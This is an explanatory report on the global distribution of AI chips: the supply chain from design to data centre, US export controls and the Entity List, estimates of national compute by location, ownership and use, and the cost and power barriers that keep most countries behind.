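# The uneven distribution of AI chips and the difficulty of getting allies to cut off China's chipmaking suppliers

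## AI chips, the firms that make them, and what an export control is

AI chips are processors designed to carry out the enormous numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions that modern AI requires. The main families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game chips), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and, in China, Huawei's Ascend. Companies use them to train AI models and to run the finished models for customers.

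The United States dominates the use of these chips. About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone there, and about 10% has gone to China, a figure that includes the chips China makes itself, according to *AI chips*, the hardware pages of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. American firms also dominate chip design. The five largest designers, four American firms and Huawei, had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia alone accounts for about half of those chips and more than 66% of their computing power.

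Yet the US government cannot by itself stop China from making AI chips. It can ban Nvidia from selling there, and at times it has. But a Chinese factory making Chinese-designed chips needs machines, spare parts and chemicals, and the only good suppliers of several of these are Dutch, Japanese or German. Following one chip from design to data centre shows where the US position is strong and where it depends on other countries.

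### One chip's route to the data centre

Nvidia began shipping its B300 chip in mid-2025. Its engineers design such chips in the United States, largely with software from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits layer by layer on round slices of silicon called wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A B300 contains two large dies that work as one processor.

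TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, including those designed by Google, Amazon and AMD, an American rival of Nvidia. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that TSMC's capacity at generations below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

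That ratio doesn't compare AI chips alone, though, because TSMC's advanced lines also make chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four big American designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. China's 7-nanometre lines make little except Huawei's phone processors and AI chips. But a TSMC wafer has denser circuits, so it yields more computing power than a Chinese one.

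The processor needs data as fast as it can compute, so the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HBM comes mainly from South Korea, whose firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the market, Goujon and colleagues report. The American firm Micron has the rest. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI found that its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025. All three makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

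SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron ship the memory to TSMC, which joins it to the logic dies in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. In late 2024 and early 2025, this step limited production more than making the dies did. TSMC has since expanded, but Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD still take 80 to 85% of its CoWoS output.

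A packaged chip is of little use until somebody builds it into a server. Nvidia assembles some servers itself, but most of its chips go into machines that other companies build or sell, including Dell and Supermicro in the United States and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan. The usual Nvidia product for this generation is a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 GPUs with 36 ordinary processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an HSBC estimate that such a rack of B300s sells for about $3 million.

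Because so many buyers are assemblers, chips sold to Taiwanese companies usually go to customers elsewhere. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan.

The last step is installation. The owner, often a hyperscaler such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, has to supply everything else the chips need, which Epoch AI lists as networking switches, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and a large site holds hundreds of thousands of them. The B300 is designed in the United States and most often installed there, but making it depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

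### The firms that supply the factories

TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung depend on the firms that sell them machines and materials. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. It is the only company that makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can weigh 165 tons. The German optics firm Zeiss makes the mirrors and lenses in ASML's machines. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that produce EUV light by striking droplets of tin.

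Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, leads in machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop the film after exposure. It also competes in several other kinds of tool. Applied Materials, in California, sells the broadest range of machines for laying down thin films of material. Lam Research, also in California, specialises in etching, which removes material according to the pattern. KLA, the third large American toolmaker, builds instruments that inspect wafers for defects.

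The materials come largely from Japan. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the biggest producers of blank silicon wafers. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the leading makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive film. Goujon and colleagues list photoresist, design software and advanced tools among the goods over which the United States and its partners together hold a monopoly.

Demand for these machines is intense. Epoch AI notes that SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its EUV machines to get more memory.

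Chinese factories buy from the same toolmakers wherever the law allows. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, and they come from a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's. But Goujon and colleagues write that SMIC's production lines depend heavily on foreign tools and on the foreign firms that maintain them. Foreign suppliers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. China's own toolmakers are growing fast, but some machines are hard to replace.

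### Counting in H100-equivalents

Comparing countries requires a common unit because chip counts can mislead. A count treats weak and powerful chips as equal, and it also depends on what is counted as a chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped (Blackwell is the generation that includes the B300). You et al. point out that Huang counted the two dies in each package separately, so the figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense.

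Analysts therefore often convert everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The yardstick is peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

An H100 has a rating of about 1,980 trillion such operations per second. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, You and colleagues use 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, which makes one 910C worth a little under 0.8 of an H100. They estimate that Huawei produced about 600,000 of these chips in 2025, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is uncertain because Huawei publishes no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so the researchers doubled its 16-bit rating. Recent American chips are each worth more than one H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them,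 which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

Rated speed leaves out a good deal, most clearly memory. Nvidia's H200 and H100 have the same rated speed, so a count based on it treats them as equal. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 against 80 for the H100, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth against 3.35. A chatbot produces its answer a piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read much of the model from memory again, so the H200 can serve noticeably more users even though its arithmetic is no faster.

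Networking matters as well, because large models run across many chips at once and a slow link slows them all down. Software also matters. Engineers have spent well over a decade tuning programs for Nvidia's chips, so a rival chip with the same rating may deliver less of its rated performance in practice. The unit also doesn't account for electricity use. Goujon and colleagues cite a comparison in which Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

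These omissions can make a large difference. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) uses an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while its rated 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The H100-equivalent is still the best available unit for comparing whole countries, because the data exist for nearly every chip. But it probably overstates the capability of China's chips somewhat, because Chinese firms have difficulty getting the best memory.

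### Export controls, licences and the Entity List

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or services to certain buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the rules that affect chips. Some rules apply to a type of good and a destination, such as any chip above a given performance level bound for China, while others apply to a particular buyer.

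A licence is official permission for a particular export. An export control differs from a ban because officials can grant licences. They can refuse nearly every application, approve nearly every one, or attach conditions. The American policy on selling AI chips such as the H200 to China sets conditions. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, officials must refuse a licence if they judge that Chinese orders would take supply away from American customers. The number of chips China receives therefore depends on how officials calculate the effect on American supply, and can't be predicted from the text of the rule alone.

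The United States restricts sales to particular buyers mainly through the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies and other organisations. Anyone who wants to send them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, often even for items that could otherwise go to China without one. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list.

The Commerce Department also listed Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of storage chips, in 2022. The listing hurt YMTC at first, but the company turned to Chinese toolmakers, which now reportedly supply more than half of its equipment. By early 2026 it had 13% of the world market for its type of chip. A listing therefore doesn't always cripple a firm permanently. But YMTC's recovery is weak evidence of how a listing would affect AI chipmakers because, as Goujon and colleagues note, its storage chips depend much less on advanced lithography than AI chips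 do.

Other governments run their own licensing systems. ASML applies to the Dutch government for a license to ship a controlled machine to China, and Tokyo Electron applies to the Japanese government. The United States also claims legal authority over some goods that foreign firms make abroad, which allied governments do not always welcome.

### Controls on chips and controls on the tools to make them

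Governments control exports of both finished AI chips and the tools for making them, and the two kinds of control work differently. If the US government refuses a licence for 10,000 H200s, China immediately has 10,000 fewer H100-equivalents than it would have had, unless smugglers or foreign cloud companies make up the loss. Controls on chips are also easy to reverse. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules, and later that year it partly loosened its controls.

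Refusing an export licence for an etching machine lowers the number of chips that a Chinese factory can make in later years, but takes away no computing power this year. The size of the effect depends on what the factory already owns and whether a Chinese machine could do the job. A lithography machine that ASML delivered years ago can still print chips today if somebody supplies the spare parts, software and engineers to keep it running, so governments argue about servicing as well as new sales.

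Components fall in between. According to You and colleagues, Huawei relied on TSMC for logic dies and on foreign suppliers for HBM until the US tightened its export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American restrictions closed off that trade. A country that can't get these parts from abroad can still design AI chips, but it has to learn to make the dies and memory itself, and for that it needs chipmaking tools.

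The US government also has less power over chipmaking tools than over AI chips. A few companies in California design the most sought-after AI chips, so an order to them covers most of what China would like to buy. Three of the five largest toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are also American, and Washington can stop their sales directly. But if it stops only theirs, Tokyo Electron can take over some of the orders, and ASML can keep selling and servicing whatever the Dutch government permits.

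## Three ways to count a country's AI chips: location, ownership and use

A country's AI chips can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies can use, often by renting them from somebody else. If an American cloud company owns Nvidia servers in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese firm, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. An analyst needs the count by location to know which government could send inspectors, and the count by use to know what Chinese firms could train. China's share of the world's AI computing power is about 10% by location, 5% by ownership and perhaps 14% by use.

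### Location

Epoch AI works out location mainly from customs records. This is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so chips bound for data centres elsewhere must cross a border. Epoch AI researchers Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz traced those shipments and added an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. Their October 2026 results, published in the institute's *Geopolitics of AI*, gave the 72% American and 10% Chinese shares since 2022, which are still the best figures available.

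The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China has a larger share of the world's chips, about 18%, than of its computing power, because it relies more on slower chips.

Customs records can be wrong about where chips are. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A count based on the Malaysian records alone would place more than $3 billion of servers in the wrong country. Customs forms also tend to give a category of goods and a dollar value, so computing power has to be estimated.

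Before the customs data came out, the usual figures were about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They come from a dataset of individual AI supercomputers that researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The researchers estimate that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because outsiders can verify so few systems there. The difference in method could account for the entire gap between the old 15% and the new 10% for China, so the two figures don't establish that its share fell by a third in a year.

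### Ownership

To count chips by owner, Epoch AI estimates how many of each kind the designers have sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling.

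The 71% covers only five companies, so the total American share must be higher. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, also owns a large number of AI chips, as do smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" loosely. It does not apply strict legal or financial tests, and may credit a technology company with a data centre that outside investors partly own. It credits rented chips to the cloud company, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with almost none. It does not try to determine where the chips are located. "China" covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to companies based in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

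Those exclusions probably explain most of the gap between China's 5% by ownership and 10% by location. Nine smaller Chinese designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, have supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents, based on figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. That is roughly 1% of the world total. Smuggled chips add about another 3%, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding both to the 5% gives about 9%. This is close to 10% partly by luck, since the customs data run into 2026 and don't reliably include smuggled chips.

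### Use

Nobody has a good figure for use by country. When a company rents chips in another country, customs has no shipment to record. The cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish that information. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would say.

It is difficult to estimate how many chips even a single company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, all American. The easiest case is OpenAI, which has disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales which chips OpenAI was probably adding each year, then divides the total power by what each installed chip draws. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate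 calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the estimate relies largely on a figure from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The range for Google DeepMind is wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among that laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

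The user of a chip can also be hard to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sells the output to its own customers, so one could assign that computing power to either company. The choice may change a developer's total by 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Adding up the chips used by the best-known AI labs would not give a national total either. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30% of what was running. Much of the rest ran advertising systems, search features and cloud customers' workloads.

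ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of all those sold, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million (9 to 24%). About 1.8 million of these are in China, which fits the customs data well. The other million or so are chips abroad that Chinese firms can reach over the internet, and ChinaTalk calls this part "the mother of all uncertainties". To estimate it, the newsletter set a plausible range for each known overseas site, added the ranges up in a simulation, and multiplied the result by a largely guessed factor for undiscovered sites. A companion article worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI models would need and reached nearly the same total, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates have such wide errors.

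Shares by use also needn't add up to 100%, because a chip that a Chinese firm could rent this month may be available to an American firm next month. ChinaTalk counts the chips that Chinese firms can access, which may be more than they use.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 Oxford study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, offers a simple way to classify countries other than the United States and China. It draws on a census of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These companies divide their data centres into "regions", clusters of linked sites near a city, and customers choose a region when they rent computing power. In October 2023, the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to record which of five Nvidia GPUs, if any, each region offered.

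They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, and 49 of those 101 were in the United States and China. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

| Group | Best GPU for rent in the country, October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training models | United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, France, Britain and India |
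| Compute South | V100 (2017), suited mainly to running finished models | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All the rest |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted to know which governments could impose rules on AI training inside their own borders. A count of regions works reasonably well for that purpose, because even one suitable region gives a government something to regulate. But it is a poor measure of a country's computing power, because a region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, yet China was well behind in computing power. Cloud companies treat the real quantities as highly confidential. The ten experts interviewed for the study generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type, so true quantities would probably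 widen the American lead.

The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, private clusters such as Meta's, and government supercomputers. Finland falls in the Compute Desert although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Taiwan falls in the Compute South despite its chip factories. A country whose best rentable chip is an A100 could hardly train a leading model in 2026, so the 2023 definition of the Compute North would need to be stricter today.

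### Renting across borders

The Malaysian example at the start has real counterparts. The largest uncertain item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. US rules prohibit Tencent, another Chinese technology company, from buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it reportedly gained access to 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud provider. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites this case, which Barron's reported in December 2025, in support of tighter rules.

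Renting AI chips remotely is generally lawful. US export controls apply to shipping a chip, and cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power isn't an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the controls, doesn't explicitly let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let officials require a licence for it. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described such access as lawful.

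Sources disagree about how useful rented chips are to a Chinese developer. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably rule out large-scale training. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues found in interviews that developers could usually send training jobs to American cloud regions from elsewhere without a significant loss of performance. That seems more plausible, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips in the same building. Distance matters more for a product such as a voice assistant, where the user is waiting for an answer.

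If Microsoft owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the chips there count towards the UAE's total by location and the American total by ownership. The Emirati government can inspect the building and set conditions for its use, but Microsoft is also subject to American law. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US Cloud Act of 2018, under which American law enforcement can demand data from a US company wherever its servers are. Even the owner's nationality may be unclear, as with the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati firm, is to build and to operate with several American companies.

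A start-up in Nairobi might rent Google's GPUs in the Netherlands. In the 2023 census, South Africa was the only African country with GPUs for rent, and it had a single cloud region with V100s. The GPUs the start-up rents don't count as Kenya's by location or ownership, and they don't count by use either, because nobody tracks small cloud customers by country. The start-up can still train a model if it can pay, but its access depends on a foreign company and foreign law, and the Kenyan government has no say over the data centre.

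### How the UAE came to rank second

In the Oxford census, the UAE had three cloud regions, none with GPUs. Two years later, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely copied ranking by TRG Datacenters, placed it second in the world. The ranking listed 23.1 million H100-equivalents for the UAE, 39.7 million for the United States and 400,000 for China, which came seventh. The UAE figure can't be right, because the whole world's stock was about 20 million at the end of 2025.

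TRG took its numbers from the supercomputer dataset behind the old 75% and 15% figures. That dataset lists planned sites as well as working ones, with a column to tell them apart, and TRG evidently added up both. The entries that Epoch AI marked as planned account for almost the entire total of every country between the United States and China:

| Country | Total in the ranking (H100-equivalents) | Large planned sites in the dataset | Planned years |
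|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 2027 |

The UAE's 22.5 million is the sum of two entries, 20 million for the full Abu Dhabi campus and 2.5 million for the second phase of OpenAI's Stargate UAE project. Stargate UAE is part of the same campus, so TRG seems to have counted some of the future chips twice. Epoch AI's researchers had warned in their notes that both figures were very rough guesses based on the sites' planned power supply. The American total has the same flaw, and appears to include a rumoured Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents that the researchers had marked as unlikely.

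TRG's own page credits the UAE with about 188,000 chips. To supply the computing power listed, each would have to be more than 120 times as powerful as an H100, and no such chip exists. The figures don't match because the total includes the computing power of the two giant Abu Dhabi entries, but the dataset has no chip counts for them.

China ranks so low partly because its companies reveal little about their existing systems and even less about their plans. The Federal Reserve economists avoided the problem by charting existing and planned sites separately, and left China out of the chart of plans.

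## Why most countries have few AI chips even where sales are unrestricted

Germany, Japan and France are the best test of how markets distribute AI chips when export controls don't limit sales. All three are rich American allies, and no US rule limited how many chips they could buy while they fell behind. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that capped sales to most countries, and the Trump administration later rescinded it, as Egan recounts in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security. The framework exempted all three countries from the caps.

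Japan, Germany and France also started from a strong position. Japan's Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, and Germany and France had long run large public machines for physics, weather and engineering. Epoch AI found that by May 2025 all three had only marginal shares of the world's AI supercomputing.

The European Union has kept adding AI chips, but more slowly than the United States. The data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* show that the computing power of known AI clusters grew more than 13-fold in the EU and 50-fold in the United States between January 2022 and July 2025. Relative to the US total, the EU total fell from 22% to 6%. The data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters, but trade figures show a similar pattern. EU imports of servers and related parts were worth 46% of US imports in January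 2022 and 19% in July 2025, although that customs category also includes ordinary servers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the change to the dominance of large American companies. A government usually buys a supercomputer every few years, out of a research budget. Fugaku cost roughly $1 billion, including development, an amount Amazon now invests in less than two days.

### A few large buyers, and the customers behind them

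Amazon expects about $220 billion in capital spending (buildings and long-lived equipment) in 2026, Google $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Together the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for about two thirds of Amazon's spending that quarter, and much of the rest went to retail. Still, no company in Germany, Japan or France buys AI chips on a similar scale.

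The hyperscalers can spend so much because they already have the customers. Google uses some of its chips for its own search and advertising businesses and rents out others. Cloud companies have more than $2 trillion in signed orders still to fulfill, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that customers who rent AI chips from Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon or Microsoft also tend to buy more ordinary storage and computing from the same company.

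A new German cloud company would have to find customers before it could borrow the money to buy AI chips. Nvidia told investors that lenders typically won't finance an independent data centre until a customer commits to renting its capacity for years. The AI developers that could sign such a contract are mostly American.

Credit is a problem even for the best-known AI developers. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a data-centre campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. SB Energy, which is developing the campus, belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. Some Japanese capital is therefore paying for a site in Ohio, close to a customer, so a shortage of capital can't be the whole reason that Japan has few AI chips.

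Companies elsewhere may have been right to hold back. S&P Global noted in March 2026 that analysts could not yet connect the hyperscalers' AI investments to appreciable returns. By the third quarter, the spending had pushed free cash flow (the cash left after investment) below zero at Amazon, Google and Meta. A cautious board in Munich or Tokyo could look at those results and decide to rent AI chips rather than buy them.

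### What 100,000 chips cost

Nvidia's plans for the Ohio campus can be scaled down to estimate the price and power needs of a smaller cluster. The first phase has about 4.25 gigawatts of power, and Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment there to have about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 to $200 billion in revenue. At the same ratio, 100,000 GPUs would need about 0.28 gigawatts.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the price of a data centre built with the new Vera Rubin chips at about $60 billion per gigawatt, $40 billion of which would go to Nvidia.

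| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, servers and networking | $40 billion per gigawatt | $11.3 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment and the rest | $20 billion per gigawatt | $5.7 billion |
| Gas-fired power station | $2,500 per kilowatt, not included in Huang's figure | $0.7 billion |
| Total | | about $18 billion |

The estimate assumes that the 1.5 million GPUs belong to the first 4.25 gigawatts, not a later extension. This is likely, because 4.25 gigawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt comes to $170 billion, well inside Nvidia's range. It also assumes that each package counts as one GPU and that a small buyer pays the same price as a large one, which is probably optimistic. The price of the power station is a round figure for a new gas plant. Nvidia has an interest in how investors see these numbers, but the split between equipment and buildings fits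 what Google reports. Fitzgerald notes that Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking, and the other 35% on data centres.

An $18 billion cluster would cost Amazon 8% of a year's capital spending, or about one month's worth. Suppose a middle-income country has a $400 billion economy, about the size of South Africa's, and its government, universities and companies together spend 0.6% of national output on research and development. That is $2.4 billion a year, so the cluster would cost more than seven years of the country's research spending. Brazil's economy is roughly five times as large and spends roughly twice the share on research, so the cluster would cost about nine months of its research spending.

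Germany spends well over $100 billion a year on research, so it could afford a cluster of 100,000 chips, but it lacks a buyer with enough work for that many. In much of Africa and Latin America, the price alone rules out the purchase.

### Power and permits

Electricity prices have little effect on the cost of running a cluster, though people often blame them for Europe's small share. Running at full load all year, the cluster would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours, which costs around $170 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment would cost about $2.2 billion a year if the owner writes off the servers over six years, as Google does, and everything else over 20. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the total, excluding interest and staff, by about 7%.

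Getting the power at all is harder. Huang told investors that a buyer now has to secure land, a power supply and a building shell two or three years ahead. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s, whatever their developers were willing to pay. If a company buys chips this year but waits three years for a connection, the chips will be a generation or two old before it can use them.

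The hyperscalers have secured power on a scale that other buyers can't match. S&P Global (2025) reported that AWS added 3.8 gigawatts in the 12 months to autumn 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is built from a database of known sites, projects that all of Europe's AI data centres will have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The comparison is rough, because the AWS figure includes power for ordinary cloud services and the European database leaves out sites below 10 megawatts.

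But power is scarce in the United States too. Egan warns that energy supply and permits threaten America's ability to build large AI data centres, and sees an opening for countries with spare energy and quick approvals. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered capacity late. If power were the main cause of the uneven distribution, the American share should have begun to fall, but it is still rising.

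Within Europe, electricity supply probably has more influence on where the chips go. Most of Europe's AI computing is now in the Nordic countries, which have plentiful hydropower. Europe 2031 forecasts that France, with its large nuclear fleet, will hold 37% of the European total by 2031, compared with 9% each for Norway and Germany. It also forecasts that Europe's capacity will grow tenfold by then, to almost 21 gigawatts, but that its share of the world total will be slightly above 5%, about the same as now.

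### Who gets chips when supply is short

In August 2026 Nvidia reported that its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. It expected sales to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough parts, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year. Nvidia has since raised its forecast, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but supply still limits its sales.

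Long contracts settle much of the allocation of AI chips before the chips are made. Nvidia is raising prices, but price alone doesn't determine who gets them. Nvidia starts by securing components. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, mainly for memory, and had reached $390 billion by November. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make the substrates that packaged chips sit on, have also agreed to expand capacity for Nvidia.

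Memory makers have good reason to prefer such a customer, because a new production line costs billions and takes years to build, and a buyer who commits early removes the risk that its output will go unsold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. Logic wafers were easier to get than HBM because the AI chip designers could outbid makers of phone and PC chips for existing wafer capacity, while HBM had hardly any other buyers to outbid.

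This competition for parts determines which companies can get their chips made, but has less influence on where the chips end up. A French company designing its own AI chip would struggle to get memory for it, but if it bought Nvidia's chips instead, it would benefit from the memory Nvidia had reserved, as long as Nvidia had chips to sell.

Buyers in these countries also have to compete with the hyperscalers, which commit to large purchases in advance. AWS has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, though not all of that was for chips. A university or regional cloud company that waits for this year's budget before ordering is competing for the chips that remain.

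Nvidia doesn't publish a rule for dividing its output, but its accounts suggest some of the considerations. It gives certain customers with strong credit ratings longer to pay for large orders, and it has offered guarantees to selected customers whose credit is too weak to secure sites. A customer with a building and a power connection ready can also start using the chips at once. Nvidia probably also has reason to favor Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and could shift more work to those chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's November filing, lists five cloud companies with the first Vera Rubin systems: CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Only Nebius, a Dutch company, is based outside the United States.

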